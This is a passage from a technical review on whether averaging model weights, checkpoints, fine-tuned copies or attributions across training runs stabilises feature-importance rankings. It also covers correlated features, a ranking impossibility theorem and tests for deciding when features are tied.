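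The formula gives a rough estimate of how alignment could affect XTab. With ten masks and a correlation of 0.4, each layer would keep 46% of its variance. If these reductions multiplied across layers, the signal would shrink about tenfold over six weight matrices, compared with 1,000-fold for unrelated weights. But the calculation is exact only for the first layer, and the correlation comes from other kinds of network.

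The REPAIR method rescales every hidden unit in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation over the training data match the averages for the two original networks. With this correction, averages of aligned digit classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy with up to 27 layers, compared with up to six without it. The table shows the accuracy of averages of two aligned image classifiers.

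| Networks | Data | Accuracy before rescaling | Accuracy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| Wide ResNet20, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| Wide ResNet20, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

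The single ResNet18 networks reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so rescaling recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The averaged ResNet50 remained about 20 percentage points below the single networks on ImageNet. Layer normalisation needed little correction, probably because it rescales the signal for each new input, which keeps the losses from building up. Batch normalisation instead uses fixed values from training.

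Rescaling without alignment is unlikely to fix a feature ranking, because it would enlarge the random products along with the useful ones, and most of the signal in a deep average would still be random.

### Aligning more than two networks

XTab averages ten masks, and matching them in pairs can give contradictory results. If unit 1 of network A matches unit 4 of B, unit 4 of B matches unit 2 of C, and unit 2 of C matches unit 3 of A, no ordering of the units satisfies all three matches. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by choosing all the permutations together. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that most evidence for the conjecture concerns pairs of networks, and does not show that a single ordering of one network's units suits all the others at once. In its experiments with three networks, the barriers fell as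 the networks became wider, so such an ordering may exist for very wide networks.

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed aligning each network in turn to the average of the others, and repeating this until nothing changes. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the others are not yet aligned at the start, so their average may be a poor network and therefore a poor target. It instead proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for eight networks, but ten networks can't be paired evenly in every round.

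Repeated alignment can also be slow. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies it to networks that learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. Aligning the whole collection took too long, so the researchers aligned a random sample of 1,000 networks and used their average as a fixed reference for the rest. The rescaling step extends more easily to larger groups, and *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) includes a version of REPAIR that works for any number of networks.

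*TwistedMerge* (2026) merges three or four small networks that are closer in size to XTab's masks, with 32 or 64 units per hidden layer, each trained from its own seed. Plain averaging did poorly, and alignment recovered much of the lost accuracy. An alignment method that makes the permutations consistent reached 84.8%, and the paper's own method, which selects among several ways of merging, reached 86.9%. A greedy soup, which adds a network to the average only if this does not reduce validation accuracy, did slightly better at 87.1%. Since plain averaging did poorly, the greedy soup may often have kept just one network, which would preserve accuracy but not stabilise a feature ranking.

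Newer work still focuses on the units that match poorly. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) averages only the most similar units of two networks and keeps the others separate. The result is an ordinary parameter average if every unit matches and an ensemble if none does. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (November 2026) chooses permutations that reduce the interference between one network's weights and the other's features, which is the same kind of interference that the mismatched products cause in a plain average.

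Theory also suggests that narrow networks are difficult to align. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn from the outputs of another network. As the networks get wider, the barrier that remains after alignment follows a double descent: it falls, rises, and then falls again only once the networks are wide enough.

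### Whether alignment improves feature rankings

These studies mainly measure loss, accuracy and the size of activations, so they do not show whether an aligned average ranks features more reliably than a plain one. Better predictions do not guarantee a better ranking, because networks that predict the same labels can have different gradients. Alignment also can't make runs rely on the same features. If one credit model has units that respond to income and another has units that respond to savings, reordering the units will not make them match.

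XTab's masks would suit a direct test because they are small and SynRank has a known order. A researcher could train several separate sets of ten deep masks and compute three rankings from each set, using the plain parameter average, the parameter average after alignment and rescaling, and the average of the masks' scores. If alignment solves the problem, the second ranking should agree across sets and match the known order more often than the first. It would also have to do better than the third to justify the extra work, because averaging scores requires no alignment at any depth.

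## Averaging within one run or from one starting point

Networks that share part of their training usually keep their hidden units in the same order, so a researcher can average their parameters without aligning them first. The researcher can average checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during a single run, or fine-tune a pretrained network (continue its training on a new task) several times and average the resulting copies. Both methods take less computation than repeated training from scratch. But networks with a common history tend to resemble one another, so their average can still depend heavily on the seed or on the pretrained network.

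| Method | Extra training | Variation it can reduce | Variation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights of late checkpoints | Little or none | Fluctuation late in the run | Differences between seeds |
| Averaging attributions over epochs | None | Changes from epoch to epoch | Differences between seeds |
| Averaging the weights of fine-tuned copies | One fine-tuning run per copy | Differences between fine-tuning seeds | Differences between pretrained networks |

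### Why the hidden units stay matched

When two checkpoints come from the same run, a few epochs apart, each hidden unit in the later one developed from the unit in the same position in the earlier one. It usually still responds to similar inputs, so averaging the checkpoints combines weights that serve similar functions.

If the checkpoints are close together, the averaged network also behaves like their ensemble. Let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of the parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$. For small differences,

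$$f(x;\theta_t)\approx f(x;\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_t-\bar\theta).$$

The differences $\theta_t-\bar\theta$ add up to zero, so the last term disappears from the average over all checkpoints:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x;\theta_t)\approx f(x;\bar\theta).$$

The same reasoning applies to input gradients wherever they change smoothly with the parameters. In that case, averaging the parameters gives nearly the same signed gradients as averaging the explanations, but this does not hold for networks trained separately.

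Sharing only the initial weights is often not enough. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), copies of one network were trained on the same data in different random orders. When the copies separated at the start of training, the error rose along the straight line between their weights for all but the smallest network. The rise disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on small photographs, or the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

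### Averaging the last part of a run

The best-known way to average checkpoints is stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. Ordinary training reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, until the weights settle. Stochastic weight averaging keeps them moving:

1. Train the network normally for most of the planned time, such as 75% of it.
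2. Continue with a constant learning rate, or with one that falls and jumps back up in cycles.
3. After each epoch (a full pass through the data) or each cycle, add the current weights $w$ to the running average of the $n$ earlier sets: $\bar w \leftarrow (n\bar w+w)/(n+1)$.
4. If the network uses batch normalisation, pass the training data through the averaged network once more to recompute the stored means and standard deviations.

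The method needs memory for only one extra set of weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that single checkpoints lay near the edge of a region of low error, while their average lay closer to its centre. Ten epochs of the method raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) averages the latest 2 to 20 checkpoints of a language model to reduce fluctuations in task performance.

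### What one run leaves out

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examined how much of the variation between networks a single run covers. Checkpoints from one run made similar predictions on small photographs, while networks with different starting weights disagreed much more. New networks generated around a trained one, for example by applying dropout or drawing random weights based on its recent checkpoints, also made predictions close to the original's. The contrast with separate runs was greater on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

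A simple model shows the consequence for feature scores. Suppose that a feature's score differs between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and fluctuates between checkpoints of one run with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{check}}$. If the fluctuations are independent, the average over $T$ checkpoints has variance

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{check}}^2}{T}.$$

If the standard deviations between runs and between checkpoints within a run are both 0.05, a single checkpoint has a total standard deviation of 0.071. Averaging 20 checkpoints from one run reduces this only to 0.051, whereas averaging the final checkpoints of five separate runs reduces it to 0.032. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually correlated, so averaging 20 of them would help even less than these figures suggest.

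Averaging within a run can still make the predictions of networks trained from different seeds somewhat more alike. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) used a running average that gives recent weights more influence. They trained several image classifiers with three seeds each and counted the test images on which two seeds predicted different classes. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, disagreement fell from 18.8% to 11.7% for a ResNet-18, but only from 23.7% to 20.1% for a VGG-16. Over all five combinations of network and dataset, 52% to 85% of the original disagreement remained. Early stopping may account for part of the improvement, because they took the averaged network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss but trained the ordinary network to the end. They did not measure attributions.

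With boosted trees, too, extending one run did not replace training several. Caraker and colleagues also trained single models with about 15,000 trees in sequence on the synthetic data where averages of separate models had a stability of about 0.98. These long models had a stability of 0.938, below the 0.958 of an ordinary single model. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so an early chance choice between correlated features influences all the later trees.

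### Weight averaging in text models

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, tested whether weight averaging makes explanations more similar across seeds. They trained convolutional networks and LSTMs, which process a text word by word, to classify film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes. Both had an attention layer, which gives each word a weight. With ten seeds per model, typically 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds.

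Their averaging goes further than the standard method by updating the average after every batch from the start of training and replacing the network's weights with the average at the end of each epoch. A norm-filtered variant records the size of each change in the weights and updates the average only when a new change exceeds the mean of those on record. It then restarts the record.

The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy over ten seeds, in percentage points.

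| Dataset | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, norm-filtered | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, norm-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.79 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes, hospital notes | 2.26 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| SST film reviews | 1.01 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Anaemia, hospital notes | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| AgNews | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Tweets | 2.65 | 0.54 | 1.79 | 0.45 |

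Madhyastha and Jain report an average fall of 72%. This matches the figures for the convolutional networks, which work out at 72% without the filter and 73% with it. The figures for the LSTMs work out at 55% and 61%. Mean accuracy changed little in most cases, but the convolutional networks' accuracy on the diabetes notes fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

The explanations also became more similar. In one comparison of convolutional networks, both kinds of averaging reduced the difference between the seeds' attention weights, measured by relative entropy, by about 60%. The norm-filtered variant also increased the overlap between the top 20% of words according to gradients and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the text. The researchers tested gradients and LIME on two datasets each and reported the gains only in charts.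 Attention results with 100 seeds on three datasets showed the same pattern.

Relative entropy may also have fallen because resetting the weights to an average that includes early training kept the network from changing much, leaving its attention more evenly spread over the words. Two nearly uniform distributions have a low relative entropy even if they rank the words differently. The overlap of top words is therefore better evidence of stable rankings, but it concerns explanations of individual texts. The researchers also did not compare weight averaging with averaging the explanations from the ten seeds.

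A later test with a pretrained language model was less encouraging. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, fine-tuned ALBERT on film reviews with ten seeds and, within each run, averaged the weights from the end of each epoch, starting with the third. They measured whether the seeds made the same mistakes using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they excluded one seed with unusually low accuracy, averaging raised kappa from 0.23 to 0.36 for the first four remaining seeds, but only from 0.39 to 0.41 for all nine.

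### Averaging attributions over epochs

Gyawali and colleagues averaged importance scores rather than weights over epochs. They trained a small fully connected network on the handwritten digits of MNIST for 200 epochs and a deeper convolutional network on the photographs of CIFAR-10 for 100. For each of five random starts, they compared the average scores over all epochs with the scores from the epoch that had the lowest validation loss. They computed the scores using gradients, LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input.

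Averaging clearly increased the correlation between random starts on MNIST but only slightly on CIFAR-10. It also reduced the instability of individual pixels. Pixels with weak signals were more unstable, partly because of how the researchers defined instability and signal strength. They measured instability as a pixel's standard deviation across starts divided by its mean score, and used the same mean score as the signal strength. A pixel with a low mean therefore looks unstable even if its standard deviation is ordinary.

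The researchers then tested whether averaging helps to select the right features with knockoffs, synthetic decoys that imitate the correlations between the real features but carry no additional information about the outcome. If $Z_j$ is the importance of feature $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ that of its decoy, the difference is $W_j=Z_j-\tilde Z_j$. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its decoy as above it. The number of large negative differences therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are false. The method selects every feature with $W_j\ge T$, where

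$$T=\min\left\{t>0:\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q\right\}$$

and $q$ is the accepted share of false discoveries. With $q=0.2$, for example, 25 features can pass a threshold at which four decoys win by the same margin, because $(1+4)/25=0.2$.

The simulated data had 1,000 cases and 500 features, of which 25 were relevant. For each dataset, the researchers trained networks with three depths and 100 penalty strengths for 300 epochs, which gave 90,000 sets of scores. They averaged 500 of these sets, either those with the lowest validation loss or a random sample that favoured unusual, influential ones. The table shows the power (the share of relevant features found) at the middle of five signal strengths.

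| Scores used | Power | Relevant features found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model with the lowest validation loss | 0.527 | 13.2 |
| Average of the 500 with the lowest loss | 0.559 | 14.0 |
| Average of 500 influential sets | 0.600 | 15.0 |
| Best single setting, known only in hindsight | 0.615 | 15.4 |

Both averages controlled false discoveries. In a separate stability test with five random starts, averaging increased the Jaccard similarity of the selected features, which was lowest when signals were weak. This test used one dataset and one setting for each signal strength, and the results appear only in a chart. The gain in power is modest and comes from combining network designs as well as epochs, so the contribution of epochs alone is unclear.

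Averaging over every epoch selected far fewer features on real data from a study of Alzheimer's disease, with 675 people and 7,596 protein measurements. The best single model selected 46 features, while the average over all models and epochs selected only 8. The two averages of selected models found 60 and 61. Gyawali and colleagues attribute the low number to the many poor models from the training paths. They treat a higher count as a sign of greater power, but nobody knows which of the proteins truly matter.

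Newer work suggests that late epochs of a fine-tuning run add little new information. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports a cosine similarity between 0.80 and 0.98 for the mean attributions of consecutive checkpoints during most of training. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked the word attributions of two small language models over five epochs and classed them as stable from epoch 3 in every run. However, the rule for stability required the average of two consecutive changes to be no larger than the median of the run's four changes. If the changes shrink steadily, epoch 3 is always the first to meet this condition, whatever their size. The result therefore shows that the attributions changed less over time, but not that they had settled. Neither study's measure compares one seed with another.

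### Averaging fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuned copies differ from checkpoints because each has its own seed. If copy $i$ changes the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ by $\delta_i$, the average of $M$ copies is

$$\bar\theta=\theta_0+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\delta_i .$$

As $M$ grows, the random part of the changes cancels out and the common part remains. Even a new, randomly initialised output layer causes no mismatch, because the pretrained units feeding it and the classes it predicts have fixed positions.

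Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) called such averages model soups. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, 72 times on ImageNet with different hyperparameters. The average of all 72 copies was 79.97% accurate, close to the best single copy at 80.38%. A greedy soup, which leaves out copies that lower accuracy, reached 81.03%, and an ensemble of all the copies reached 81.19%. High learning rates can move copies too far apart for averaging to work well.

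Averaging may help very little when all the copies use the same settings. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes four fine-tuning runs of a model that ranks search results, three of them with the same seed. On two groups of tests scored from 0 to 1, the averaged model scored 0.001 and 0.003 higher than the four models' mean score. Runs usually differed by about 0.003.

Copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are not always compatible. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such copies tend to share a region of low loss, but Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found exceptions in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They compared copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows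 from another, the copies formed two clusters with a loss barrier between them. One cluster tended to rely on shared words regardless of their order, while the other was more sensitive to sentence structure. An average of copies from both clusters may describe neither strategy, so the loss between copies is worth measuring before combining them.

The gain from averaging depends on how much the copies' explanations differ. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with five seeds and found that 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had attention-based flip rates above 10%. If one of the five seeds disagrees with the rest, the flip rate is 40%, so all five agreed on the remaining pairs, apart from any ties. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

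In a larger test, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*) fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model for each task and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the words. They correlated each copy's explanation with the average explanation of the others. When a first name identified each class, the correlation was nearly 1. When one class had no identifying word, the correlation for that class was only about 0.7, although the copies classified every test text correctly. Explanations were also less stable for separating news from opinion than for separating astrophysics from mathematics abstracts.

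If each copy's explanation is a common pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average of many copies implies a correlation of about $0.7^2=0.49$ between two single copies. By the formula given earlier for explanation averaging, two separate averages of ten copies each would then have a correlation of about 0.91. Averaging the explanations of fine-tuned copies should therefore work well here, but Loncour and colleagues did not compare separate averages.

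As of late 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether averaging the weights of fine-tuned copies of a model stabilises feature rankings. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) notes that research on merged models mostly examines their behaviour. In its tests, merged language models generally performed between their parent models, yet their internal representations sometimes encoded grammar better than either parent's. A merged model that performs well therefore may not rank features as its parents do on average.

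### Checking against fresh seeds

A ranking that stays the same over the last 20 epochs can still change with a new seed, so a within-run average needs a test with separate runs:

1. Train about five runs with fresh seeds on the same data, and save the same late checkpoints in each.
2. For each run, compute the feature scores of the final checkpoint and those of the within-run average, using the same cases throughout.
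3. Compare the ten pairs of runs, first using the final checkpoints and then using the within-run averages.
4. Average the scores over the five runs and check whether the first run's ranking differs from this average for any features that matter.

Suppose the scores from final checkpoints correlate at 0.60 between runs on average, and the within-run averages correlate at 0.65. The formula for independent runs predicts a correlation of 0.88 between averages of five final checkpoints, and 0.90 if each run contributes its within-run average instead. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the additional seeds. Since the five runs already exist, the researcher should average them. If the within-run averages correlated at 0.98, one run might be enough, unless the order of features with close scores matters. Five seeds are too few to establish a small improvement, as the results for ALBERT showed.

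Comparisons of weight averages should use separate groups of fine-tuned copies, such as two groups of five with no copy in common. Agreement between the groups would show stability only against the randomness of fine-tuning. To include the randomness of pretraining, each group has to start from a different pretrained network. Pretraining several networks is too expensive for most large models, but Khurana and colleagues mention a public set of BERT models pretrained from different starting weights, which would allow such a test. The test should compare the groups' attributions, because averaging weights across separately pretrained networks would bring back the problem of mismatched hidden units.

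## Correlated features: when more runs produce a tie

Suppose features A and B are nearly identical and a researcher trains a Lasso model on many bootstrap samples. The Lasso penalty tends to keep one feature of such a pair and drop the other, so each run gives one of them a score of 10 and the other a score of 0. If each feature is kept in half of the runs, both average about 5, a score that neither received in any single run. More runs bring the two averages closer together instead of showing which feature ranks higher.

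Boosted trees also favour one copy, but less completely. Once an early tree splits on A, it removes part of the signal that A and B share, and A tends to keep its lead in later trees. Caraker and colleagues call this first-mover bias. In their simulations with groups of five equally important features, adding trees to a single model concentrated more of the credit on one feature. The concentration did not grow when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the scores.

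### Why no ranking can match every run

A researcher might want a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful if it places A above B whenever a model scores A higher than B.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model a run produces.
- It is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two good models order some pair of features differently. Suppose model $f$ scores A above B and model $f'$ scores B above A. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features higher. If it places A above B, it must do so for both models because it is stable, but then it is not faithful to $f'$. If it places B above A, it is not faithful to $f$ for the same reason.

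The proof does not depend on correlation or on any particular attribution method. Correlation matters because it makes such pairs of models easy to find. If A and B play the same role in the population, swapping them in a good model produces another model with the same expected loss but the opposite ranking of A and B.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The result is certain but modest, since it amounts to showing that one fixed ranking can't agree with two rankings that contradict each other. It also doesn't determine which property to give up. The ranking from a single run is complete and faithful to that run's model, but another run may change it. An average over many runs can be stable, but it will contradict some of the runs unless it leaves the disputed pairs tied.

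Alphabetical order is a stable and complete ranking, which contradicts the researchers' further claim that every method produces either a complete but unstable ranking or a stable average with ties. Ranking features alphabetically is useless, but software can produce a similar ranking by breaking ties in column order, as may have happened with L2X on the SynRank data. A stable order between two nearly identical features is therefore not evidence that one matters more.

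### Claims that need further assumptions

The theorem does not determine how often rankings change or how unevenly a model divides the credit. To answer those questions, Caraker and colleagues add assumptions about how training works, and their full system has 16 axioms. One makes a feature's score proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Others fix the number of splits. Let $c$ be the correlation between two features and $T$ the number of trees. The feature that the first tree uses gets $T/(2-c^2)$ splits, and the other gets $(1-c^2)T/(2-c^2)$. The ratio of their scores is then

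$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-c^2}.$$

At $c=0.9$ the formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was only 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. A correction factor brings the formula close to the results for single-split trees, but it does not fit the deepest trees well.

The Lean proofs guarantee that these conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real boosted trees. Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. Both came from assuming that any collection of models is balanced, meaning that each correlated feature takes the lead in the same number of models. The impossibility theorem uses none of the 16 axioms.

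### What averaging achieved

The proposed remedy is DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The name refers both to the procedure described earlier, which selects up to 30 varied models from 200, and to a plain average of SHAP scores over models trained with different seeds. The main test of the plain average used simulated data with 1,000 cases and ten features in correlated groups of five. The table shows how often two features from the same group changed order.

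| Method | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| One model, with SHAP scores from bootstrap samples | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Average of 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Confidence intervals, leaving overlapping pairs unranked | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bootstrapping the SHAP calculation for one model did not help, because it leaves the model unchanged. The confidence-interval method had the fewest flips but ranked only about 55% of the pairs. The average ranked every pair, so this test produced no ties.

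These results do not fit the theory for interchangeable features. If A and B are interchangeable, two models should rank them in opposite orders half of the time, and so should two averages, however many runs each contains. In another simulation at $c=0.9$, pairs of single models ranked them in opposite orders 48% of the time.

The difference probably comes from the data. In the simulation with 48% flips, each seed also changed the train-test split. If the averaging test kept the data fixed while the seeds changed, chance patterns in the 1,000 cases could favour one feature in every run. Averaging would then make the order more repeatable by revealing those patterns.

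A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose that the gaps created by the data are normally distributed around zero across pairs of features, and that each run adds independent normal noise. Let $a_M$ be the correlation between the gaps in two separate averages of $M$ runs on the same data. The two averages then disagree about the order with probability

$$\frac{\arccos(a_M)}{\pi}.$$

A flip rate of 18.7% for single models corresponds to $a_1=0.83$. The earlier formula for averages of independent runs then gives $a_{25}=0.992$ and a predicted flip rate of 4.0%, close to the observed 3.7%. For $c=0.5$ and $c=0.7$, the predictions are 3.4% and 3.5%, against observed rates of 3.8% and 3.1%. Real differences between the features' effects would produce the same pattern. But if the features are interchangeable, a second team with new data would get the opposite order half the time, even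 if both teams averaged thousands of runs.

An experiment by Caraker and colleagues, which paired each of seven simulated datasets with each of seven model seeds at $c=0.9$, supports the same conclusion. For the best of 30 tuned models, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in feature scores and the data for 38%. With the full DASH procedure, the figures were 16% and 74%. In absolute terms, the variance due to the choice of model fell by 86%, but that due to the data fell by only 31%.

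The same study reports that averaged rankings were also more accurate. However, the researchers defined the correct ranking as one that divides credit equally within each correlated group, which is what averaging tends to do. They acknowledge that this is a choice, because A can legitimately be the only important feature in a model that uses A and ignores B.

Caraker and colleagues also state that averaging 25 models brings the flip rate below 1%. They may have confused the flip rate with the variation in scores, which is what the caption of the supporting chart describes. On the breast cancer data, with each of three boosted-tree libraries, at least one pair of features still had a flip rate of 48% after averaging 25 models.

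### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how often rankings of correlated features change. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each dataset and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about its order. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52, or 68%, had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

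The researchers consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair near the threshold. But chance can also push pairs over it, and one such pair is enough to count a dataset toward the 68%. A pair with a true 5% chance of appearing in the minority order crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. Among 50 independent pairs like this, at least one would cross it 98% of the time. The unstable pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter. The survey therefore does not show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, although the researchers suggest this in their introduction.

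Correlated features can keep a stable order if one contributes much more than the other. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. It is less clear how large the difference has to be. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one set of simulation results and 0% in another.

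In the breast cancer experiment described earlier, 87% of feature pairs were unstable for neural networks, against 37% for boosted trees. Near-copies can't account for most of the networks' unstable pairs, because only 21 of the 435 pairs have a correlation above 0.9. The networks disagreed about "worst perimeter" and "worst area" 40% of the time, slightly less often than boosted trees did. Caraker and colleagues did not average the networks' scores, so this experiment shows that the networks' rankings are unstable but doesn't test whether averaging would stabilise them. Better evidence that averaging helps neural networks comes from Black and colleagues' ensembles.

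### Deciding when two features are tied

Averaging over finitely many runs almost never gives two features exactly equal scores. Caraker and colleagues prove exact ties only for balanced ensembles, in which each feature leads in the same number of models. An ensemble of 25 models can't be balanced between two features, because 25 is odd. With five interchangeable features, random seeds would produce a balanced ensemble of 25 only about 0.2% of the time. An exact tie also requires the features to receive identical scores when they lead and identical scores when they don't. In the simulations with $c=0.9$, the scores of equally important features had a standard deviation of about 18% of their mean after averaging over 30 seeds, compared with 23% for a single model.

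Identifying a tie therefore requires a decision rule. Caraker and colleagues treat features as tied if the Z statistic introduced earlier is below 1.96. They state that a value above 1.96 means a flip rate of about 2.5% or less, but that figure applies to the average of 25 runs. By their formula, the chance that a single run gives the wrong order is roughly $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, which is 35% when $Z=1.96$ and $M=25$.

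A $Z$ value below the threshold is not evidence that two features are equally important when there are few runs, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. The scores for "worst perimeter" and "worst area" differ by only about 4%, and the estimated gap is 0.15 times the noise. The expected value of $Z$ would still pass 1.96 at about 171 runs and reach 4.7 at 1,000, so more runs would turn this tie into a ranking.

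An equivalence test addresses both problems. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that matters, $\Delta_0$, before looking at the order, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average difference:

$$\bar D \pm t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt M},$$

where $t$ is about 1.7 for 25 runs and approaches 1.645 for larger numbers. Then:

1. If the whole interval lies between $-\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_0$, report the features as tied.
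2. Otherwise, if the interval excludes zero, report their order.
3. If neither condition holds, report the order as unresolved.

The first step is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Caraker and colleagues use this kind of test to compare two ways of averaging, but not to decide whether features are tied.

The table applies the rule to the earlier example, in which differences below two percentage points do not matter and the noise is six points per run.

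| Runs | Average difference | 90% interval | $Z$ | Result of the Z-test | Result with a two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 | 0.8 | Tied | Unresolved |
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 2.5 | Ordered | Ordered |
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.8 | Tied | Tied |
| 400 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 4.0 | Ordered | Tied |

Confirming that two features are tied takes more runs than ranking one above the other. In the example, ranking two features that are two points apart takes 25 runs if the chance of error is to be 5%. But with 25 runs, the interval extends slightly more than two points on either side, so no result could confirm a tie. An 80% chance of confirming a tie between two equal features requires about 80 runs. If only the seed changes between runs, the tie applies only to the dataset used.

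### When the mean describes no run

Caraker and colleagues argue that the mean is the best way to combine runs, because the Cramér–Rao bound implies that no unbiased method can have a variance below $\sigma^2/M$. This limit holds for normally distributed scores but not for every distribution. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median has about half the variance of the mean in large samples. Among weighted averages of independent runs, however, equal weights give the lowest variance whenever that variance is finite.

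Low variance is also of limited use if the mean does not describe what the models do. Suppose the Lasso model from the opening example has a third feature, C, which scores 6 in every run. A scores higher than B in 11 of 20 runs, and B scores higher than A in the other 9.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in 11 runs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Score in 9 runs | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Median | 10 | 0 | 6 |

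The mean ranks C first, although C came second in every run. The median ranks A first and B last, but their positions would have reversed if B had won two more of the runs. The difference between A and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10.2, so $Z$ is 0.44 and the Z-test would treat them as tied. It would also treat two features as tied if both scored close to 5 in every run, so it doesn't distinguish models that each use both features from models that each use only one, as they do here.

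The mean is still the correct estimate of the expected attribution, but it doesn't show which feature a typical model relies on most, or how much the information shared by A and B matters.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Importance distributions show the scores from many models instead of reducing them to one number. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly and colleagues draw bootstrap samples, find the set of good models for each sample, and calculate a feature's importance in every model in the set. For $B$ bootstrap samples with sets of good models $\mathcal{R}_1,\dots,\mathcal{R}_B$, the estimated share of scores at or below a value $k$ is

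$$F_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\#\{f\in\mathcal{R}_b:\phi_j(f)\le k\}}{\#\mathcal{R}_b}.$$

A researcher can use this distribution to report a feature's average importance and its interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the scores. The bootstrap step matters because the set of good models, and the range of importance within it, can change a lot between samples. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method as a much more stable way to measure importance than using a single model.

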